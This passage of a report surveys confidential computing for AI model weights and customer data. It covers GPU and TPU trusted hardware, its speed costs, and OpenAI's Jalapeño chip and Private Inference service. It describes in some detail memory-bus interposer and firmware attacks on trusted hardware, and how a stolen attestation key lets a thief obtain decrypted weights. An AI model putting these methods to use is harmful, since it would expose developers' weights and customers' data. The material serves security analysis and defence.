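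Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" for Google's own services that processes requests from users' phones and has properties "comparable to a typical TEE". It uses security hardware that Google added to TPUs from the sixth generation, Trillium. Only attested programs can run on these machines, and administrators cannot open a command line on them, even in an emergency. Google handles the attestation internally. Its systems check the machines against Google's reference values and then give approved servers a secret key. The user's phone checks for that key and does not examine a report from the TPU.

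Google hired the security firm NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days reviewing the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, concluded that the system protects users well against a malicious insider, but that Google as an organization could still extract their data. Google designs the chips and runs Borg Prime, the system that decides which servers are genuine. The reviewers considered this risk unavoidable with current technology, since whoever builds the hardware could always add a hidden way to get data out. The arrangement suits Google, which owns both the Gemini models and the machines, but it is much less useful to an outside developer that wants to keep its weights from its cloud provider.

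On 9 November 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, part of its eighth generation of TPUs (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as optimized for "secure and confidential inference" by regulated companies and governments, and does not describe any other TPU this way. AMD, which supplies the host processors, calls it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*).

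So the Google representative was right in October 2025 about what customers could rent, although TPUs did have the security features that others had pointed to. Google Cloud still listed TPU 8tx as "coming soon" in mid-November 2026, so customers could not yet rent a confidential TPU.

It is also unclear how much of the protection is in the TPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t, a training chip that Google had announced in April without mentioning confidential computing. The most visible change is in the host, where an AMD EPYC processor replaces Axion, Google's own Arm-based design. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google switched because its audited confidential software runs only on x86 processors, the family that includes AMD's and Intel's.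 The TPU may already have had the necessary barriers and needed a host with a TEE, or the system may depend mainly on the host. The difference matters to a developer that wants its weights to stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator.

The table summarizes what each maker offers. "Native" means that the accelerator has its own TEE.

| Chip | Protection | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, one GPU | Native; encrypts traffic with the processor, isolates memory without encrypting it | Early access July 2023, general availability April 2024 |
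| NVIDIA Hopper, eight GPUs | As above for a whole server; NVLink traffic unencrypted | Added after the single-GPU release |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (data center) | Native; also encrypts NVLink traffic | Announced March 2024; supporting Apple's service on Google Cloud by June 2026 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Native; covers a rack of 72 GPUs | Announced January 2026 |
| AMD Instinct | Bridged from the processor's TEE | As of early 2026 |
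| Amazon Trainium | Nitro isolation; no documented TEE on the chip | As of early 2026 |
| Google Trillium and later | Hardened platform for Google's own service | Described November 2025 |
| Google TPU 8tx | Confidential inference for cloud customers | Announced November 2026, not yet available |

### What customers can rent

Microsoft, NVIDIA's early partner, made confidential H100 machines with one GPU each generally available on Azure in September 2024. Google Cloud announced its H100 machines in April 2024 and released a preview that October. Its *From clicks to clusters* later announced their general availability. Google Cloud added the RTX PRO 6000 in a preview in June 2026, and its *Release notes* record that a machine type with one of these GPUs became generally available on 7 August.

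That GPU has 96 GB of memory, so the 500 GB model would need at least six. A developer could not spread the model across several machines because, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, its confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs cannot form clusters. Customers also cannot reserve the H100 version in advance, which makes it a poor basis for a large public service. Google Cloud's generally available products are therefore better suited to a hospital or bank running a medium-sized model than to a developer of leading models. Apple worked with Google on the host's software to get something more ambitious.

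Google has made progress on two other parts of OpenAI's first measure. In June 2026 it released open-source software that encrypts a prompt on the customer's device and decrypts it only inside an attested TEE, much as OpenAI had proposed. It also began letting customers of Confidential Space, a service for joint work on private data, use Intel's verification service to check attestation reports. Customers who do so trust Intel, rather than Google, to confirm that Google cannot see their data.

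Smaller companies sell software that uses the same hardware. Edgeless Systems, a German firm, built Continuum on confidential virtual machines with H100s. NVIDIA describes it as protecting both users' prompts and the model's weights from the cloud provider and from the company that offers the service. Because customers cannot realistically inspect all the code that runs a model, Continuum puts that code in a version of gVisor, the sandbox that OpenAI used for its higher-risk research jobs. The code can communicate only through a component that encrypts every answer, so it cannot write a prompt to a disk or send it elsewhere.

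### The cost in speed

Confidential mode slows the movement of data in and out of the GPU but not the GPU's arithmetic. The overall loss therefore depends on the share of time that a job spends on transfers:

f = t_transfer / (t_transfer + t_compute)

If confidential mode makes each transfer take k times as long, and transfers do not overlap with computation, the whole job takes 1 + f(k − 1) times as long, where f is the fraction of its time the job normally spends on transfers. The slowdown is large for a job that spends half its time on transfers and slight for one that spends 1%.

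A language model produces text in pieces called tokens. To produce one token for one user, the GPU has to read nearly all of the weights from its own memory, which takes longer for a larger model. The transfers to and from the processor consist mostly of commands and the tokens themselves, which are small whatever the size of the model. Suppose that they take 0.1 milliseconds per token in ordinary mode and 0.4 in confidential mode, so that k is 4. These two figures are only illustrative. An H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 GB per second, which gives the following results:

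| Model | Size of weights | t_compute | f | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 2 GB | 0.6 ms | 14% | 43% |
| 8 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 16 GB | 4.8 ms | 2% | 6% |
| 70 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 70 GB | 20.9 ms | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The delay is 0.3 milliseconds in every row, which is large relative to 0.7 milliseconds but trivial relative to 21. Serving many users at once also makes the delay relatively smaller, because the GPU does more computation for each round of commands.

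Measurements fit this pattern. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested models including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The performance loss was below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest model and for long inputs. Some of the researchers work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, so they had an interest in a low figure. But Chrapek and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar one in *Confidential LLM Inference*. H100s processed 4–8% less text in confidential mode, and the loss shrank with longer inputs and with more requests handled together. They also ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel processors with TEEs, where throughput fell by less than 10%, though such processors are much slower than GPUs to begin with.

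Large models lose less speed in confidential mode only if their weights stay in the GPU's memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, so an H100 with 80 GB would have to fetch at least 60 GB from the host for every token. This takes 1.2 seconds over an unencrypted connection at roughly 50 GB per second, but 15 seconds at the 4 GB per second that limits the H100's confidential mode. Because transfers take up nearly all the time, the job runs about 12 times as slowly in confidential mode. A developer would avoid this by using more GPUs, so support for several linked GPUs matters for performance as well as capacity.

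### Training across many machines

Training is much harder to protect than inference because the accelerators have to share far more data. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU has a full copy of the model and learns from different examples. After every step, the GPUs exchange the corrections they calculated for each weight and average them, so the copies stay identical.

Suppose four GPUs train an 8-billion-parameter model and must average 16 GB of corrections at each step. The usual method requires each GPU to send about 24 GB, which takes about 0.05 seconds over NVLink on an H100. If the data instead had to pass through the processor's encryption at 4 GB per second, sending it would take 6 seconds. A step with one second of computation would then take about seven seconds, and the GPUs would be idle for most of it. Overlapping the exchange with computation would help only a little, because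 the exchange takes much longer.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that with four GPUs in separate TEEs and every message between them encrypted, training steps took eight times as long on average as without TEEs, and 41.6 times as long for the worst-affected model. The slowdown grew with more GPUs. It also tended to be greater for larger models, the reverse of the pattern for inference, because the GPUs have more corrections to exchange.

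These figures are for encryption with little hardware support. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink should avoid most of the overhead within a server, and Vera Rubin should do so within a rack. But training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators in many racks, and NVLink's encryption does not cover the separate network between racks. Google Cloud does not allow clusters of confidential GPU machines, so confidential training at this scale is impossible there. elsiejang1 also notes that Hopper does not support large-scale confidential training and that Blackwell is only beginning to address the problem. Chip makers have therefore done much more to protect weights on the machines that serve customers than on the research machines that produce them.

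### Tying weights to approved hardware

Developers can use a key service to tie weights to authorized GPUs, but each has had to write its own rules and software to do so. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, which it intends as an open standard for this. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a preliminary specification with a software library and a public set of tests.

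OPAQUE designed it for developers whose customers run the model on their own machines. The developer signs a list of conditions and delivers the weights encrypted. When the customer starts the model, a key broker checks attestation evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the conditions require it. The protected program receives the decryption key only if all the evidence meets the conditions.

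The developer can also withdraw access later by refusing further requests for the key. But a program that is already running has the weights in memory, so withdrawal can take effect immediately only if the program is designed to stop.

Most confidential computing products are meant to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the model. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says that this one "protects the model from the customer". This is harder, because the customer owns the building and can take the machine apart. Pogorelec points out that the broker cannot tell a genuine chip's signature from one made with a key an attacker has extracted from the chip.

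The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together as one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder for the decryption key, so it does not test any hardware. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses made-up root certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence. Passing it confirms that the software follows its own rules but does not show whether a particular server would keep the weights secret. OPAQUE reports that it separately ran the exchange on a real H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors, hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. Outsiders who want the same assurance have to repeat that hardware test on the machines they plan to use.

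## Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have taken attestation signing keys, or the secrets behind them, from both Intel and AMD server processors, so the extracted-key problem that Pogorelec raised is a practical one. OpenAI's May 2024 post conceded that processor TEEs "have had their share of vulnerabilities" and that the GPU versions would not be flawless either. Processor flaws also matter for GPUs because the H100 depends on a processor's TEE. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX, and more have appeared since.

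### Tapping the memory

A server processor's TEE encrypts the data it writes to memory modules, the removable boards of memory chips beside it. An attacker who can open the server can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot, and then watch or interfere with the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but deterministically. The ciphertext c depends only on the key K, the memory address a and the data d:

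c = E(K, a, d)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is identical both times. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of the 2025 attacks. An eavesdropper who has learned which ciphertexts correspond to a few likely values can recognize those values without decrypting anything. Code that makes digital signatures is especially exposed because it often processes its secret key a few bits at a time, looking up each group in a small table. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries, and an eavesdropper who recognizes the entry learns four bits of the key.

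Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, describes an attack from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University that used this weakness to extract keys from SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs. WireTap worked on Intel servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Researchers from the same universities then extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and published it as TEE.fail in October 2025. A later poster on TEE.fail by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the cost at under $1,000 in second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

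TEE.fail works against both AMD and Intel processors. On AMD's Zen 5 generation, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. On Intel's fifth-generation Xeon, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports and on which both SGX and TDX depend. The Intel machine had the company's fully trusted "UpToDate" status at the time, so installing every patch would not have prevented the attack.

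Other interposers alter what the processor reads. Battering RAM redirects protected addresses to memory locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it, says the hardware cost less than 50 euros. It works only with DDR4. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes an attack on DDR5 that uses $159 of parts. It exploits the lack of freshness in server TEEs, meaning the processor can't tell whether encrypted data in memory is the latest version. The interposer drops selected writes, so the processor reads the old data and decrypts it without detecting an error.

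On TDX, DDRop switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory unencrypted. It also gave an attacker's virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, so that it passed attestation. TDX's stronger integrity mode, which is off by default, prevents the debug-mode attack but not the false attestation. The attacker needs control of the host's software and only one brief visit to the server.

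Chip makers accepted these weaknesses to cover more memory. Chuang and colleagues report that the version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 MB, while the server version covers up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors. According to *TEE Anchor*, it is unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a hardware fix, since Intel has already discontinued the more resistant version, partly because of its effect on performance.

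### Attacks through software

A dishonest cloud provider can carry out some attacks without opening the server. Mior, which researchers at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, is among the most serious. AMD's processors record which virtual machine owns each page of memory in a table, which a security co-processor fills in when the server starts. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, the attacker diverts the co-processor's reads and writes to another device. Startup appears to succeed, but critical protections are missing. The hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation report.

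Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 processor, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect its users even then. Two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, corrupted the same table at startup. AMD's fix for Fabricked does not address Mior, and the startup process may well contain more such flaws. It is harder to say whether AMD's design is worse than its competitors', because researchers have not fully studied the equivalent parts of Intel and Arm platforms, as XCA notes.

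Skyfall, published in the same week by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, lets a hypervisor read data that the processor leaves behind when a virtual machine fails to start. The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, though they had modified the test machine to pause at a moment that helped the attack. A key that decrypts model weights would pass through the same kind of memory. StackWarp, from the German research center CISPA, manipulates programs in AMD's confidential virtual machines without reading their data. The CISPA researchers demonstrated it against RSA keys.

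| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Processors or TEEs affected | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Up to about $1,000 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 | Confidentiality and attestation (SGX) |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Confidentiality and attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical and host software | Under $1,000 | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 | Confidentiality; Intel attestation; GPU attestation bypassed |
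| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access and host software | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Integrity; confidentiality and attestation on TDX |
| Fabricked (2026) | Host software | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Confidentiality and attestation |
| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | A device such as a graphics card | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and 4 | Confidentiality and attestation |
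| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Confidentiality |
| StackWarp | Host software | None | AMD Zen 1 to 5 | Integrity of programs |

NVIDIA's first general release of confidential computing on H100s required processors from AMD's Zen 3 or Zen 4 generations or Intel's fifth-generation Xeon line. Each is vulnerable to at least one attack in the table.

### Why a leaked attestation key matters more than one secret

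A thief who steals the data key for the 500 GB model in the earlier example can decrypt that file, but the developer can encrypt the next model with a new key. A thief who steals a processor's attestation key can obtain later models too. The thief writes a report that describes an ordinary, unprotected computer as a confidential virtual machine running the developer's approved program, then signs it with the stolen key. Because the signature is valid, the key service accepts the report and sends the data key, and the thief decrypts the weights into memory the thief can read. This attack works against every service that accepts reports from that processor until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key.

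Chuang and colleagues demonstrated such a deception on applications built with dstack, Phala's software for running programs in TDX. They ran a notebook service and a language-model interface without a TEE, and both passed Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation. They could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not need a key from a GPU. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can also replace the program that is supposed to rule out borrowed GPU attestations, so the GPU's report no longer proves much.

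Guards at the developer's data center cannot prevent this, because an attacker could buy a suitable server and steal the key from its processor at home. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users verify the hardware's location or accept reports only from listed processors in physically secure places. OpenAI's proposal to encrypt weights for particular GPUs follows similar reasoning, but TEE.fail shows that the key service must check the processor's identity as well as the GPU's.

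A list of approved processors would not stop Mior or DDRop if the attacker works inside the approved data center, because the forged measurement would come from a genuine machine on the list. For Mior, the developer can at least refuse to release keys to servers without AMD's fixes, since attestation reports include the firmware version.

AMD processors sign attestation reports with a key derived from a secret seed and the firmware version, so a key stolen from old firmware should be useless after an update. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the seed from AMD's Milan processors. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the key for a patched version and pass an unpatched machine off as up to date.

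Attackers can also exploit how clients connect to attested machines. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's evidence while the client encrypted its data for a malicious server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes this to the protocol's focus on the software rather than the server's location. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, from Edgeless Systems. An AI developer could send the key to its model weights to a malicious server in the same way.

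### What researchers have found in the GPU

Of the independent studies described here, the analysis by Gu and colleagues examines the H100's confidential mode in the most detail. The researchers did not recover any weights. Besides the exposed message headers, they found that the host can infer the size of a transfer from how long it takes. They recommended encrypting the headers and disguising the timing, and reported their findings to NVIDIA. These leaks are much less serious than the processor attacks.

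Other researchers have found flaws in NVIDIA GPUs, including cache side channels and weak isolation between users of the same chip. Gu and colleagues point out that attacks exploiting these flaws typically assume the attacker and victim share direct access to the GPU. If a confidential virtual machine has exclusive use of the GPU, an attacker would first have to break into the virtual machine to get that access.

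The H100 is also harder to attack physically than the processor, because its packaged memory has no slot for an interposer and opening the package could easily destroy the chip. According to Chrapek and colleagues' *Confidential LLM Inference*, NVIDIA's later B100 encrypts its memory as well, but they could not measure the overhead because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time.

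OpenAI's warning about GPUs is therefore harder to judge than its warning about processors. None of the attacks in the table extracted a GPU's own signing key or read its protected memory. This is only mildly encouraging, because NVIDIA's design is largely closed and researchers have had much less to examine.

The record of attacks supports OpenAI's original request that weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. If only the GPU could decrypt them, an interposer on the processor's memory would capture only ciphertext. The GPU would also have to check the program using the weights, since a hostile host could otherwise instruct the GPU to send them back.

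### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD do not regard the physical attacks as failures of their products. In its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it "does not plan to provide mitigations" because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, but acknowledges that the work extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

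For software attacks, by contrast, AMD has issued a microcode patch for StackWarp and lists firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. But it planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall only in November and for Mior only in December. Customers would then still need a BIOS update from their server's maker, and cloud tenants must wait for their provider to install it.

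The vendors have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. They documented the exclusion before these attacks, and Chuang and colleagues agree that server TEEs are designed for data centers whose operators provide physical security. Some of the systems that TEE.fail broke were blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine at home, a use the vendors had warned about. Protecting a terabyte of memory against someone with a probe would also make it slower.

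But the exclusion applies to the data center technicians whom OpenAI specifically wanted to stop, and who open servers as part of their job. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, anyone who tampers with hardware in transit, and governments that compel access among those who could install an interposer.

A technician acting alone would still struggle to use DDRop, because it requires control of the host's software, which a provider can withhold from the people who replace memory modules. A spy agency could get around that separation by bribing a technician and breaking into the host remotely. The equipment's low price matters little to an agency that could have afforded $170,000. It matters more that DDRop's interposer takes only minutes to install and runs at full memory speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they were bulky and had to slow the memory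 down.

Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is adding physical tamper protection to its Versal Gen 2 line of programmable chips. The protection does not cover the server processors targeted in these attacks.

### Which attackers trusted hardware still stops

On an up-to-date server, trusted hardware still stops other tenants, ordinary cloud administrators, and intruders with administrator rights on the host from reading the weights. These are the people most likely to get near the weights without entering the building, so the protection is worth having despite the published flaws.

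Protection against an engineer who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS depends on having the latest patch. Attackers may also know of unpublished flaws. A developer that relies on AMD's processors should expect to update its list of acceptable firmware several times a year and to take servers out of use when a fix is late.

Trusted hardware protects against technicians and others who can open a server only if the building has good physical security. The operator has to keep interposers out, detect whether someone has opened a machine, and check hardware before installing it. The developer also has to restrict its key service to processors in that building, or a thief can use a key extracted from a processor elsewhere.

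The hardest attacker to stop is a provider that is dishonest or that a government compels to cooperate. It can install an interposer, take over the host and order its guards not to intervene. Current processors do not reliably protect weights from such a provider, so a developer worried about one would have to run its most valuable models in a building it controls.

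## How OpenAI and other developers have used trusted hardware

OpenAI relies on so many suppliers that it cannot run every model in a building it controls. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* names Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave among OpenAI's partners, as well as the chip companies NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras. Since 2024 OpenAI has hired specialists in trusted computing, designed a chip of its own and begun testing a confidential computing service. But that service is meant to protect customers' data, and its public descriptions do not mention model weights.

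The specialists work on a Trusted Computing and Cryptography team. OpenAI's job advertisements for the team in 2025 and 2026 mentioned confidential computation on GPUs and designing secure hardware with vendors, which closely matches the first measure in the May 2024 post. But job advertisements describe work a company wants done, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI has deployed. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 after OpenAI had started hiring for the team, still did not list encryption during use among the protections for unreleased weights.

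In September 2025 Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, called for secure execution paths in AI chips, along with kill switches. At the time, his team was close to finishing a chip.

### Jalapeño

The chip is Jalapeño, an inference accelerator that OpenAI designed with Broadcom and announced in June 2026. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk Ho and two colleagues gave that August, dates the idea for the architecture to late 2024. In late 2025, the team sent the finished design to be manufactured. OpenAI therefore began the project after calling for trusted computing in accelerators, and could have built in whatever it had asked other chip makers for.

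OpenAI has not said in its main presentations of the Jalapeño chip whether the chip has trusted computing features. The June announcement (OpenAI, 2026) describes the chip's purpose and partners. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports speed and power results, and puts Jalapeño at 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak work per watt of NVIDIA's systems. ServeTheHome's slide-by-slide account of OpenAI's talk on the chip describes the memory, the network and the programming model. None of these sources mentions attestation, memory encryption or confidential computing.

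The features are absent from three public documents, but the chip may still have them. Google, for example, did not mention confidential computing when it announced TPU 8t, which apparently uses the same silicon as the later TPU 8tx, which supports it. But Google did list a root of trust on its Hot Chips slides for Ironwood, so a company may well mention such a feature even in a talk about performance. Patents or fuller technical documents could settle the question.

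If the first Jalapeño lacks these protections, OpenAI could not easily add all of them later. The chips work in groups of 128, and the network within each group runs at 600 GB per second. The processor in an H100 server can encrypt only about 4 GB per second, so encrypting traffic at Jalapeño's speed would take dedicated circuits like those NVIDIA added to Blackwell. The traffic probably consists mostly of intermediate results computed from customers' prompts, since each chip can hold its share of the weights in its own 216 GiB of memory. Unencrypted links would therefore threaten customers' privacy more directly than the security of the weights.

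Confidential mode might also slow Jalapeño more noticeably than other chips. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-OSS 120B, one of its open-weight models, the shortest interval between tokens was 0.69 milliseconds. The worked example in the section on chip makers assumed that confidential mode adds 0.3 milliseconds per token, which would lengthen this interval by 43%. The 0.3 milliseconds was only illustrative, and Jalapeño may exchange less data with its host. Still, OpenAI promotes the chip for fast responses and would not want to lose much of that speed.

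If Jalapeño had its own TEE, OpenAI could create the identity keys and sign the firmware itself, so it would no longer need to trust NVIDIA with its weights, though it would still have to trust Broadcom and the factory. Without a TEE, OpenAI would give up the option of confidential mode when it moved a model from NVIDIA's GPUs to Jalapeño. OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of data centers "with Microsoft and other partners", so some of the chips will probably run in other companies' buildings. OpenAI is already developing a second generation, which could add whatever the first one lacks.

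### Private Inference

OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its DevDay developer conference on 29 September 2026, as part of a business package called Private Intelligence. On 25 November, chief executive Sam Altman announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's product page describes the service as an alpha, or early test version, with a preview in the API that businesses use to call OpenAI's models from their own software.

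The service runs in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". Faisal writes that prompts and responses stay encrypted while the hardware processes them, but this is probably not literally true, because a TEE like the H100's decrypts data before computing on it.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how such services let outsiders check the code that handles prompts. The provider publishes the source code and hashes of the compiled programs. The customer's software compares the attestation report with those hashes before it sends an encrypted prompt. Inside the TEE, a proxy program decrypts the prompt and passes it to the software that runs the model on the GPU. Public logs of the attestation reports and code changes let an auditor check later what ran on a given day.

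OpenAI has confirmed only the outline of its own version. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the product page, says the service combines confidential computing with strict, verifiable controls to isolate customers' data while the model runs. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026), notes that when the test began OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participants, a launch date or a price. It is therefore unclear which chips the service uses, whether customers can read the code and who can check the attestation reports. If only OpenAI can check them, customers still have to trust OpenAI's word that their data is isolated.

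Hardware is one limit on the test. Shekar, an OpenAI employee who works on the service, said the company was acquiring confidential computing capacity to expand it, according to IT之家. Shekar did not explain why OpenAI could not use the machines it already had. One likely reason is that some of its hardware does not support confidential mode, especially for a model that needs several accelerators.

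OpenAI's stated reason for the service is commercial. Altman wrote that stronger privacy would make AI useful for more work, and Faisal gives hospitals, banks and law firms as examples of organizations that have been unable to send their records to an outside provider. The service also has a legal benefit, because a company cannot hand over chats it cannot read. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, which included a guess that OpenAI was building such a system, cites The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million users' chats. But OpenAI has so far offered Private Inference only to businesses, so the service would not protect consumers' chats from a similar order.

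### Looking for misuse in data that OpenAI cannot read

A provider that cannot read prompts will find it harder to notice misuse of its model. OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, the other part of Private Intelligence. OpenAI previewed it in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It builds on zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep a business customer's prompts and answers after processing a request.

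OpenAI's existing safety checks for these customers look at each request separately. As an example of what they can miss, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. The new system looks for patterns across related requests, which requires keeping the text for a while. Either the customer keeps it on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

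When the software finds a likely risk, OpenAI receives an alert with the risk's category and severity and decides whether to act. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text, for example to appeal. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that a person can review them, because US law requires it to report such material.

Software that looks for patterns in text has to read the text, so the customer's key must decrypt it for a program that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI's August post does not specify where this program runs or mention trusted hardware or attestation. If the customer holds the key, OpenAI employees cannot open stored files, but that alone does not prevent someone from altering the program to copy the decrypted text.

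Attestation could close this gap. The customer would release the key only to a TEE running an auditor-approved version of the scanner, just as a developer's key service releases the key to its weights. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues more generally that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks as well as privacy, so a provider does not have to trade one for the other. Private Inference makes combining the two more pressing, because if prompts are readable only inside a TEE, the safety checks must run there, in another attested machine, or on the customer's side.

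Anthropic initially took a different approach, requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which 凤凰网 describes as keeping the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's key. Automated alerts go directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not need to review the data. This is close to OpenAI's arrangement and raises the same question of what protects the text while the software processes it.

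### Customers' data and OpenAI's weights

In a May 2024 post, OpenAI called for hardware that could protect both model weights and customers' data, but most of the post was about keeping weights from intruders and infrastructure providers. Private Inference is mainly meant to keep customers' data from OpenAI itself.

Much of the technology that protects users' data also protects model weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) that stops a host's administrator from reading prompts also stops that administrator from reading weights in the same protected memory. Red Hat describes a single TEE in which attestation unlocks both the customer's data and the developer's model. Google DeepMind's Gemini pilot was also meant to protect both the data and the model.

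The two uses differ in who has to trust whom:

| | Customers' data | OpenAI's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not read it | OpenAI and its cloud providers | Intruders, cloud providers and customers |
| Who decides whether to release it to a machine | The customer's software | OpenAI's key service |
| Who needs to inspect the code | The customer or an independent auditor | OpenAI |
| What the code must not do | Store prompts or send them elsewhere | Send out the weights |
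| Where other copies may be | The customer's own systems | Training clusters, backups and ordinary inference servers |

A service could therefore keep prompts private without protecting the weights. If OpenAI let an ordinary host decrypt the weights and load them into the TEE, the host still could not read customers' encrypted prompts, but an intruder on the host could copy the weights before they reached the TEE. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to keep the weights encrypted until the machine had passed attestation, as in the earlier example of the 500 GB model. OpenAI may be doing this, but Faisal and the two Chinese reports describe only how customers' data is protected.

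A small test also protects customers much more than it protects OpenAI. Each customer that joins gains protection for its own prompts, even if no other customer joins. But a thief can still take the weights from an ordinary server that runs the same model for ChatGPT, so the test will do little to prevent theft unless OpenAI moves every copy to protected machines.

Jalapeño would be better suited to protecting OpenAI's model weights than to protecting customers from OpenAI. Controlling the chip's keys would help OpenAI secure its weights, but customers would have to rely on OpenAI to vouch for the hardware. NCC Group's reviewers identified the same problem in Google's Private AI Compute. A customer that does not want to trust OpenAI has more reason to accept an attestation report based on NVIDIA's keys, although it then has to trust NVIDIA.

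Private Inference could make some thefts harder to detect. Checking a model's answers for hidden weights and monitoring for distillation both depend on access to what customers ask and receive. With Private Inference, OpenAI would have to run these checks inside the TEE or rely on limited alerts like those from Private Safety Processing.

### Other developers' systems

Apple, Google and Meta had all deployed private inference before OpenAI began its test. Their best-known systems handle consumers' requests, whereas OpenAI has started with businesses.

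Apple publishes the software that its Private Cloud Compute servers run, and a user's phone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running a published version. Users can check less of Google's Private AI Compute because Google handles the attestation itself. Meta's Private Processing lets people use AI on WhatsApp messages, which only the sender and recipient can otherwise read.

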